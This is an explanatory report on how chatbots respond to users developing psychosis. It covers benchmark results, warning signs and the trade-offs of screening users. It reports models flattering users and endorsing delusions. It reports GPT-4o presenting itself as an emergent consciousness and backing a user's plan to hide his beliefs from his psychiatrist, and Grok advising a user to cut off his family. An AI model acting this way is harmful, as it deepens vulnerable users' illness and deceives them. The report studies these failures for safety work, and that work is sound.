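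| Version of ChatGPT | Odds ratio for a worse rating, psychotic against control messages | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Auto (paid) | 9.1 | 4.2 to 21.0 |
| GPT-4o (paid, older) | 14.2 | 6.1 to 37.2 |
| Free version | 43.4 | 18.4 to 112.8 |

A separate analysis that combined the three versions gave an odds ratio of 25.8 for the free one. Headlines that it was "26 times more likely" to respond badly came from reading this as a ratio of probabilities, which it is not. If 10% of the control messages received a less than fully appropriate reply, an odds ratio of 25.8 would mean that about 74% of the psychotic messages did too. That would still be a very high rate of failure, but 26 times the control rate would be 260%, which is impossible.

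The intervals for the three versions overlap. Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, said in *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (Dolan, 2026) that they found no statistical difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5, although OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as safer. But 79 pairs of messages are too few to detect a modest improvement. The paid version of GPT-5 did better than the free one.

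Chatbots responded worse to messages that showed grandiosity or disorganised speech than to those that showed delusions. The grandiosity result is more relevant here, because several of the best-known cases involved a supposed discovery or mission. A claim of a great discovery is also harder to distinguish from ordinary enthusiasm than a complaint about hearing voices, so a chatbot that praises people's ideas will often praise someone who is becoming manic.

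These messages were all written as if by a user who was already psychotic, so the replies show how a chatbot might amplify an illness but little about how it would respond to a healthy person with a slightly odd idea. Jutla thinks testing with single messages may understate the problem, because chatbots tend to do worse in long conversations.

### Replies deep into a conversation

An early benchmark, *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), tested eight models on 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns each, in which a simulated user grew steadily more deluded. All eight tended to perpetuate the delusions. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, the models were especially likely to reinforce delusions that the user only implied. This is worrying for first episodes of psychosis, since early symptoms are often vague.

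In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Luke Nicholls and colleagues tested the effect of conversation length more directly. One of them held a 116-turn conversation with ChatGPT as "Lee", a withdrawn and depressed man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. The researchers then presented this history to five models as if it were their own conversation and added a new message, such as one in which Lee proposes to stop his medication. They repeated the test with only the first 50 turns and with no history. Raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion or adding to it, and for protective behaviour, such as questioning it or suggesting outside help.

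| Model | Average risk | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

GPT-4o changed most as the conversation history grew longer. Its risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. With no history, it told Lee that it had no emotions or consciousness. By the end, it described itself as a consciousness that had emerged from their conversations, and it supported his plan to hide his beliefs from his psychiatrist. Grok gave harmful advice even with no history. When Lee proposed in his first message to cut off his family so he could concentrate on a mission, Grok told him how to block their texts and change his phone number. Claude and GPT-5.2, by contrast, became more protective as the same history grew longer.

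This test used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the April 2025 update that made the model more flattering, so the people in the case reports may have used a more sycophantic version. Nicholls and colleagues also collected only one reply for almost every combination of model, history and message. In the two combinations they repeated five times, the replies were largely consistent.

Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, wrote a script that begins earlier in the illness. Their imagined user is stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and his 30 daily messages progress from mildly odd experiences to psychotic ideas about technology, including the chatbot. They sent the same messages to 15 models, and four psychology students judged when each model began to treat the situation as a possible mental health problem.

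Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised the problem on day 3, Claude Opus 4.5 on day 5, GPT-5.1 Instant on day 7, GPT-4o on day 22 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on day 26. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Gemini 2.5 models never did. Both GPT-5.1 models eventually recognised the problem, but neither ever suggested that the user take a break from the chatbot.

If a real prodrome went this way, someone using GPT-4o could have had three weeks of conversation before the model showed any concern. But a model can also raise concern too early, and Sterna and colleagues regard Haiku's response on day 3 as premature. Their test can't measure how often a model would raise a false alarm, because they had no matching script of a tired, lonely man who stays well.

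The script also made the user psychotic by day 30, whether the chatbot encouraged him or urged him to see a doctor. This makes the comparison between models fair, but the test cannot show whether a better reply on day 5 would have changed anything.

### Real conversations and newer models

*DelusionEval* uses conversations from real users instead of an invented one. It draws 589 excerpts from the logs of 18 people in Moore and colleagues' collection. Each model received a conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. The user's following message then came from the original log. Another model, GPT-5.1, judged whether the replies showed any of 16 kinds of behaviour. The newest models tested date from spring 2026, and companies have released others since.

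The table gives the share of replies that showed four of these behaviours. High figures are bad in the first three columns and good in the last.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Gives the user grand significance | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 6.7% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 22.3% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (high reasoning) | 19.8% | 24.2% | 23.2% | 17.7% |
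| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 33.3% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 45.1% | 30.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 49.1% | 37.4% |
| Chatbots in the original logs | 85.4% | 81.1% | 81.8% | 28.0% |

The last row exaggerates how much chatbots have improved. The researchers picked stretches of conversation in which the original chatbot had behaved in these ways, so almost any second attempt would look better. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet it endorsed delusions much less often when it answered the same messages again. The test also left out memory of earlier conversations and other features of the ChatGPT app, which may account for some of that difference. A fairer measure of progress is the fall from 36.7% for GPT-4o to 1.2% for GPT-5.4 under the same conditions. Because of how the researchers chose the stretches, none of these figures estimates how often a typical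 user would see such replies.

GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo on the delusion-related behaviours as a group, scoring about 50% against 32.3%. If validation contributes to psychosis, the risk to users could have risen when OpenAI moved from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o, and fallen again later.

Longer histories made even GPT-5.4 somewhat worse. An extra 100 earlier messages raised its rate of delusion-related behaviour by about four percentage points, after allowing for how often such behaviour had already appeared in the conversation. When users had expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 extra messages. By contrast, Nicholls and colleagues found that a longer history made a closely related model safer. They used one invented history that became blatantly delusional, whereas the real histories varied and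 may have contained fewer obvious warning signs.

### Do the most validating chatbots have the most cases?

Grok and Gemini validated delusions far more than recent GPT models in both the invented and real conversations. If validation helps cause psychosis, heavy users of Grok should become deluded more often than equally heavy users of GPT-5.4. Researchers applied a similar dose test to cannabis and found that stronger kinds carried more risk.

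Nicholls and colleagues note that Grok has been largely absent from reports of AI-associated delusions, despite having the highest risk score in their study. This is only weak evidence against a causal role for validation, because ChatGPT has had far more users and so would produce many more cases even if it were safer per person. Nobody seems to have published the figures needed to compare rates per user. People also choose their chatbot, and those who want one with few restrictions may differ in other ways from those who use the most popular one.

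A comparison over time within one product would avoid some of these problems. In the tests, ChatGPT appeared to become much less validating between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. If its agreement was causing psychosis, new cases among its heavy users should have become rarer. But this can't be assumed, because the American woman who looked for her brother became deluded again while using GPT-5, largely without its encouragement.

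### The app and the model behind it

Most of these tests used an API, which lets programmers send messages directly to a model. The people in the case reports mostly used an app, which can add its own instructions, safety filters and memory. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this difference matters in 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half through the ChatGPT website and half through the API. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a user interested in conspiracies, pseudoscience or supposed revelations, and research assistants copied its messages into the website by hand.

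GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as on the website. It referred users to outside help 40 times as often on the website. The difference was smaller for GPT-5, which behaved somewhat worse on the website. An API test could therefore overstate or understate the harmful behaviour that website users see.

On the website, GPT-5 showed about a third as much harmful behaviour as GPT-4o, but it still flattered the user nearly once per turn. The two models referred users to help about equally often. GPT-4o's referrals peaked around the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation went on. For someone whose beliefs are growing stranger, help offered late is probably more useful than help offered only at the start. GPT-5 also accepted implausible claims. It went along with the simulated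 user's claims to be riding in an ambulance and then to have reached hospital, even though the user was still typing.

A model's behaviour could also change while its name stayed the same. In August 2025, a test of GPT-5 through the API found about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in early October with the same 14 opening messages and found roughly the reverse. It is therefore risky to judge a past case by testing a model today, even one with the same name. The Danish student fell ill in the spring of 2025, and the best evidence of how ChatGPT responded to him is still his own chat log.

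## Which signs in a user a chatbot could watch for

If chatbots help cause or worsen psychosis, they might do less harm by responding differently to people who are becoming deluded. A chatbot would have to recognise these people mainly from what they type. Nobody seems to have published a study of which signs appear in chatbot conversations before a first episode, or how often the same signs appear in users who stay well. The evidence comes from case reports, interviews with people at high risk of psychosis, and patients' search and social media histories from before they were first hospitalised.

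### The candidate signs

| Sign | Evidence | Healthy people who show it too |
|---|---|---|
| Content: a secret mission, coded messages, being watched, a chatbot that has awakened or chosen the user | Common in case reports and in patients' searches before a first admission | Novelists, gamers, religious believers |
| Firmness: doubt disappears, and objections become proof | Part of the definition of a delusion, but untested as a warning sign in chats | Conspiracy theorists, stubborn people |
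| Changed habits: more messages, night use, little sleep | Mixed | Students before exams, new parents |
| Racing or disjointed writing | Moderate for disorganised thought, weak for delusions | People who are tired, drunk or writing in a second language |
| Life signs: secrecy, withdrawal, stopping medication, contacting authorities | Case reports only | Whistleblowers, patients with bad side effects |
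| Asking whether they are sane | A few cases | Anxious people |

The content of a user's messages is the easiest sign for a chatbot to notice. *Harnessing Internet Search Data as a Potential Tool for Medical Diagnosis* reports on 20 people who shared the Google searches they had made before their first admission for psychosis. Fifteen had typed delusional ideas into Google, and fifteen had looked for information about mental health. But all 20 became ill, so the study can't show how many healthy people make similar searches. Some themes also indicate psychosis more strongly than others. The belief that outsiders are putting thoughts into one's head is a classic symptom, whereas plenty of healthy people wonder whether ChatGPT is conscious.

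How firmly a user holds a belief should be more informative, because firmness separates a delusion from an odd idea. A chatbot can test this by asking what would change the user's mind. Morrin suggests that researchers ask people after a short conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue. Such answers could show a belief growing firmer over time. But a chatbot that has been defending the belief is badly placed to judge how firmly the user holds it.

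Someone who asks whether they are going mad still has some doubt, so the question is weak evidence of an established delusion. It may still be a good moment to help, because the person is asking for a second opinion. The woman on the meditation retreat asked her teacher this question shortly before she entered hospital.

Signs from a user's life are better evidence of how urgent the situation is than of whether the person is psychotic. The Danish student contacted politicians, and the 19-year-old who called his chatbot Noah skipped doses of his medication. Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend telling families to watch for social withdrawal and changes of mood. Relatives can see both directly, but a chatbot can detect them only if the user mentions them. Morrin points out that some of the patients at highest risk say the least.

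### Language in people at high risk

Speech can become slightly disorganised before a first episode. *Automated analysis of free speech predicts psychosis onset in high-risk youths* (Bedi and colleagues, 2015) analysed interviews of about an hour with 34 young people whom clinicians considered at high risk. A program measured how closely the meaning of each part of their speech followed from the last, and how complex their sentences were. Five later became psychotic, and the program classified all 34 correctly.

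That result is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that predicted that nobody would become psychotic would have been right about 29 of the 34 people, or 85%. With only five cases to learn from, a program can also easily fit quirks of those five people.

In *Language Disturbance as a Predictor of Psychosis Onset in Youth*, Corcoran, Carrillo and colleagues (2018) applied similar methods to interviews from another high-risk group. The larger project covered 93 people at two sites. One later paper gives its accuracy as 83% and another as 79%. The study is a partial replication by a team that included some of the original researchers.

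Tan, Lieu and colleagues (2025) had less success in a more recent study, *Predicting Ultra-High Risk Outcomes Using Linguistic and Acoustic Measures*. They analysed 45-second recordings of 41 high-risk people in Singapore, 12 of whom became psychotic within a year. Their programs predicted who would become psychotic no better than chance, though they had some success in predicting who would recover. Coherence did not differ between the groups. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because the recordings may have been too short and the team measured coherence differently.

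*Linguistic Markers in At-Risk Mental States Using Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Carrió and colleagues, 2026) reviews 15 studies with 1,313 participants. The reported accuracies for predicting psychosis, 79% to 100%, come from only three studies. Three studies found that people at risk spoke less coherently than healthy people, but another found that they spoke more coherently.

Even a reliable result might not apply to chatbots, because these people were speaking aloud and clinicians had already identified them as high-risk. The reported chatbot cases also mostly involve delusions, which affect how a person uses language less than disorganised thought does. *Automated speech and language markers of longitudinal changes in psychosis symptoms* followed 66 patients and tested 357 features of their speech. Several features rose and fell with disorganised thought, but after the researchers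 corrected for testing so many, no single feature reliably tracked the overall score for symptoms such as delusions and hallucinations. A program that looks for muddled language would probably miss a user who explains a grandiose theory in clear paragraphs.

### Searches and messages before a first admission

Searches and private messages are closer to chatbot conversations because people type them alone and each one is dated. Michael Birnbaum's group at Zucker Hillside Hospital in New York asked patients to share their archives and compared the dates with their medical records.

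In *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images*, Birnbaum, Norel and colleagues (2020) compared the Facebook messages and pictures of 79 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder, from the 18 months before their first psychiatric admission, with those of 70 healthy volunteers. Their program separated the groups with an AUC of 0.76, meaning it would give a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen volunteer 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The patients used more words about seeing, hearing and feeling, swore more and used less punctuation.

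The program did about as well with messages from over a year before admission as with those from the last three months. If it were detecting an approaching episode, it should have improved as the episode came closer. Some differences in wording widened towards admission, but the program may mostly have picked up lasting traits, or differences between the groups that had nothing to do with illness, such as sex. Two-thirds of the patients were men, compared with 29% of the volunteers.

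The most surprising results concern night use. *Identifying emerging mental illness utilizing search engine activity* (Birnbaum, Wen and colleagues, 2020) examined a year of Google searches by 105 people. The 36 with schizophrenia or a related disorder searched more between midnight and six in the morning than the healthy volunteers did. But they searched less at those hours in the six months before admission than in the six months before that. Their total number of searches didn't change significantly, and over the year the volunteers searched more than twice as often as they did.

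Search histories did not show heavier use or later nights as admission approached, though these seem the most obvious signs. Chatbots may be different because they offer company as well as information. The Danish student wrote to ChatGPT far more as he became ill, but a rule based on lost sleep might well have missed him, since his watch recorded about eight hours of sleep a night.

Birnbaum, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *Utilizing Machine Learning on Internet Search Activity to Support the Diagnostic Process*, trained a program on searches by 42 patients in the four weeks before their first admission and by 74 healthy volunteers. It reached an AUC of 0.74, catching 48% of the patients and wrongly flagging 14% of the volunteers. The same paper found that words about perception and anger became more common before a relapse, but the study of search timing found that they became less common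 before a first admission. This difference makes them hard to use as a warning sign.

Neither the Facebook program nor the Google one was tested on a new group of patients, and programs of this kind transfer badly to new settings. Nguyen, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Platform Detection of Psychiatric Hospitalization via Social Media Data*, studied 268 people who used Facebook, Twitter or Instagram. They scored programs from 0 to 1, combining how many of the patients a program finds with how often its flags are right. Programs averaged 0.72 on the site they were trained on and 0.43 on the others. A chatbot company would probably have to train a new program on its own users' conversations.

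### Why a trend says more than a message

Comparing a person's present behaviour with their own past may work better. In *Detecting relapse in youth with psychotic disorders*, Birnbaum, Ernala and colleagues (2019) searched 52,815 Facebook posts by 51 people who had recently developed psychosis for departures from each patient's usual pattern. An office worker who had just started writing at three in the morning would stand out in such a comparison, but a night nurse who always writes at that hour would not.

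The order in which a user raises ideas also matters. Suppose a man asks in March whether his formula is new, in April whether a government might want it, and in May how to leave his flat without being followed. Each question could be ordinary on its own, but together they suggest that something is wrong.

A chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations would receive only the question from May and might answer it with practical advice. It may not have his local time or any record of the six other conversations he has started that night. The company usually has this information even if the model does not. Neither has any record of what he tells another company's chatbot or how he behaves at dinner. If he was already in a prodrome when he started using chatbots, his chats include no healthy period for comparison.

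Using a chatbot's ordinary memory to track warning signs is risky, because it would also store the delusional story. Morrin suggests that developers try to recognise when memory and personalisation are doing more harm than good. A separate record limited to signs of risk might avoid some of the problem.

### Four people who write the same sentence

A chatbot could receive the message "I have been shown something that nobody else is ready to see" from a novelist, a religious believer, an amateur physicist with a new equation, or someone who is becoming deluded.

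A novelist who writes a line that sounds delusional will soon want to improve the wording, and if the chatbot asks whether the line is for a story, she will say yes and carry on. A religious believer may mean a similar line literally and never give up the belief, but it is not a delusion if his congregation would understand and share it. He has probably held beliefs like it for years and can discuss them with people who know him.

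The physicist is harder to tell apart from the fourth person, because for a few days he may be just as excited, wrong and short of sleep. The main difference is how they respond to objections. When someone shows the physicist an error, he checks it. He may argue or sulk, but eventually he fixes the equation or drops it. The person becoming deluded decides that somebody has tampered with the chatbot to make it lie. His idea has also spread beyond its original subject to include a parked van and a song on the radio, and he has stopped answering his sister's calls.

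A chatbot can find out some of this by asking, but much of it emerges only over days or weeks. People can also move from one group to another. A user in Moore and colleagues' logs was writing a screenplay and later came to believe it, and the patients in the Denbigh asylum had attended the same revival meetings as neighbours who stayed well. A chatbot should therefore help a user who says "it's for a novel" with the novel, but it shouldn't rely on that answer for the next three months.

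### How many flagged users would be ill

Even a very accurate detector would be wrong about most of the people it flagged, because so few users are psychotic or manic in a given week. Take OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs, and assume, generously, that all of them are really affected. Suppose that a detector catches 90% of affected users (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity). Among a million users, the calculation is:

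affected users correctly flagged = 700 × 90% = 630

unaffected users wrongly flagged = 999,300 × 1% = 9,993

share of flagged users who are affected = 630 ÷ (630 + 9,993) = 5.9%

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition. It depends heavily on how common the condition is and on how many healthy people the detector correctly leaves unflagged.

| Share of users affected | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct flags per million users | False flags per million users | Positive predictive value |
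|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 90% | 99% | 630 | 9,993 | 5.9% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 99% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.07% | 90% | 99.9% | 630 | 999 | 39% |
| 0.07% | 48% | 86% | 336 | 139,902 | 0.2% |

The second row may be closer to the truth for first episodes. If people were typically psychotic for 20 weeks before treatment, the 266,000 first episodes expected each year among a billion users would mean that about 0.01% of users were in an untreated first episode at any one time. The last row uses the error rates of the program that analysed Google searches. In that study, 72% of the people the program flagged were patients, but more than a third of all participants were patients.

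The score for delusion-related language in *AI Psychosis* has the same problem. In a test with equal numbers of delusion-related and other Reddit posts, 94% of the posts it flagged were delusion-related. With the same error rates and 0.07% of users affected, only about 1% of its flags would be right. The test was also much easier than telling an excited physicist from someone becoming deluded, because it compared posts from forums about experiences such as paranoia and hearing voices with posts from forums about subjects such as cooking, home repairs and physics. The researchers labelled each post by its forum, and two people who read 100 of the posts agreed with the labels for 80.

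Repeated checks make false alarms more common. If a detector with 99% specificity checked every user weekly and its mistakes were independent, it would wrongly flag about 41% of healthy users at least once in a year. In practice, it would keep flagging the same people, such as novelists, so it would flag fewer healthy users overall but flag some of them every week.

A second check would make the flags much more accurate. Suppose the chatbot asks flagged users a few questions, and their answers identify 80% of the affected people and clear 95% of the others. Of the 630 correct flags, 504 would remain, along with about 500 false ones, so about half of the remaining users would be affected. However, the two steps together would miss 196 of the original 700 affected people. The gain would also be smaller if the same things caused errors in both checks.

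### Responses to weak and strong evidence

If about 94 of every 100 flagged users are well, the first response should be one that a healthy person would hardly mind. The chatbot can stop supplying new code names and further meanings for number plates. It can say what it cannot confirm and mention a more ordinary explanation. It can also ask how the user has been sleeping and whether they have discussed the idea with someone they trust. The physicist would not be harmed by hearing about a possible error, and the user's answers can serve as the second check.

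Hudon and Stip recommend a similar approach, based on cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis. A therapist who uses it stays friendly and asks questions that leave room for doubt, and a chatbot could likewise shift from agreeing to asking curious questions. Olisaeloka and colleagues also suggest reminding users to take a break or go to sleep when use becomes very intense. These suggestions are sensible, but nobody has shown that they prevent episodes.

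If a chatbot abruptly refuses to talk, it may do harm that isn't obvious. Morrin compares this to a psychotherapist walking out when the conversation becomes difficult. Psychotherapy that ends too early tends to have poorer outcomes. This is only indirect evidence about chatbots, but a user who already suspects a cover-up could easily take a sudden refusal as confirmation.

A chatbot needs stronger evidence before urging someone to seek urgent care, preferably several signs together, and it should give danger more weight than strangeness. A woman who has believed for ten years that a dead singer sends her messages, and who works and sleeps normally, doesn't need urgent care. A man who hasn't slept for four nights and plans to confront the neighbour he thinks is watching him may need help that evening, even if it isn't yet clear whether the cause is mania or drugs.

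Alerting other people requires the strongest evidence, because nobody can take back a mistaken alert. If a company with a billion users contacted a relative for every flag in the first row of the table, it would send about 10 million false warnings a week. Someone should review the conversation first, and the user should have agreed to alerts while well, except perhaps when a life is in immediate danger. The choice of contact also matters. Morrin describes a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT appeared to validate his belief that she had poisoned him. Alerting his mother might have saved her life or strengthened his suspicion of her.

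### What OpenAI and Anthropic do

OpenAI has published more than its competitors about psychosis and mania. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reports that the company planned to recognise users who felt invincible after going without sleep. This combination is a good sign to watch for because elated mood and a change in sleep are each much less informative alone.

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had retrained ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 clinicians. ChatGPT also began moving some sensitive conversations to safer models and suggesting breaks during long sessions. OpenAI tested the new model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health and judged 92% of its replies acceptable, compared with 27% for the August version of GPT-5. It estimated that unsatisfactory replies in such conversations had fallen by 65% in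 real use. Clinicians found that the new model gave 39% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems.

These large improvements came after the late-August *JAMA Psychiatry* test of ChatGPT. But the 92% comes from an automatic grader that applied OpenAI's own rules, and clinicians who rated replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. The figures measure how well ChatGPT replies, not how many deluded users it recognises or how many healthy users it treats as deluded.

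In OpenAI's example of a good reply, a user says that aircraft are targeting him, stealing his thoughts and inserting new ones. ChatGPT tells him firmly that no outside force can do this, suggests ways to calm down and encourages him to contact a professional, a friend or a crisis line. The firmness seems reasonable, since he is frightened, asks for help and describes classic symptoms of psychosis. But the reply doesn't ask about sleep, and it ends with "Let's keep talking" and another question, which could prolong an already long conversation. His distress is also much easier to recognise as a warning sign than the excitement of a cheerful user who claims to have a world-changing formula.

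OpenAI's newer tools look for trends, but in risks other than psychosis. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of risk that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses in later conversations. In internal tests across several conversations, the notes improved safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide or self-harm and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. Graders rated their factual accuracy 4.34 out of 5, and users showed no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without them. The company says the work currently covers self-harm and harm to others, and it names biology and cybersecurity as possible next areas. It doesn't mention psychosis, where gradual change is at least as important.

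An alert triggered by signs of self-harm could also miss a person entering mania, who often feels wonderful and may never mention self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults choose someone the company may notify if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. The contact has to accept the role. If an automatic system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and trained staff review the situation, aiming to do so within an hour. The message to the contact gives the general reason but none of the conversation. This design includes most of the protections that an alert about psychosis would need.

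Anthropic tested Claude models by having them take over conversations about suicide and self-harm that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and the older Opus 4.1 36%. Changing course mid-conversation should also help when a user's delusion is growing, though this test doesn't measure that. Later results show less change. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a document on the model's safety tests, Anthropic reports that the model did about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests that include users' wellbeing. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it reports mixed results compared with Mythos 5. Those tests also cover many other subjects, so the overall results are weak evidence about delusions.

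Companies can also act without looking for signs in the user. In 2023 Microsoft temporarily capped the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after finding that long ones were more likely to go wrong. A cap applies to every user, so it requires no judgement about anyone's mental health, but it inconveniences many people who are well.

### Privacy, labelling and the case against screening

The best signs require the most surveillance, because a company must analyse months of private conversation to notice that a user has begun writing at night, stopped mentioning friends and become surer of a secret mission. Birnbaum's participants agreed to such analysis and downloaded the archives themselves, but most chatbot users have never volunteered for a psychiatric study. Users who learn that a company is watching for signs of psychosis may also hide their beliefs or move to a chatbot with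 fewer safeguards. People who already feel watched would have the most reason to do so, since the monitoring would partly confirm their belief.

Storing as little as possible would reduce the harm. A chatbot can adjust its reply to the current conversation without creating a lasting record. Any notes a company keeps across conversations should expire, as OpenAI says its safety summaries do. They should record what the user said ("has not slept for three nights") without attaching a diagnosis. Keeping them from advertisers, employers and insurers would also be sensible.

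Labelling healthy people as possibly ill is a separate harm. A religious person told that his prayers might be a symptom has reason to be offended, and an anxious person may worry for weeks. Some groups might also be mislabelled more often than others. In the Facebook study, 49% of the patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder were Black, compared with 14% of the healthy volunteers. The researchers found no link between race and language within either group, but a program trained on groups with such different racial makeup could still learn to associate the way some Black people write with illness. A chatbot could also harm people who already have a diagnosis by treating every practical question they ask as a possible crisis.

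Some people would conclude that a chatbot shouldn't screen its users at all. Even trained clinicians predict psychosis poorly. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which only 29% to 36% of people clinicians had identified as high-risk became psychotic within three years. In the Singapore project that Tan and colleagues drew on, the figure was about 10% over two years. A medical screening programme also needs consent and somewhere to refer the people it identifies, and a chatbot may have neither.

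This is a strong argument against giving users hidden risk scores or telling them that they may be developing schizophrenia. It is a much weaker argument against watching for signs, because a chatbot has to reply to a user who says he has been chosen for a secret mission, and agreeing with him isn't neutral. It can decline to confirm the mission and ask when he last slept without deciding whether he is ill. Many of the safest changes don't depend on detection at all. If a chatbot stopped inventing evidence for anyone's secret mission, a novelist would have to tell it that she was writing fiction, but the chatbot would need to know much less about everyone else.
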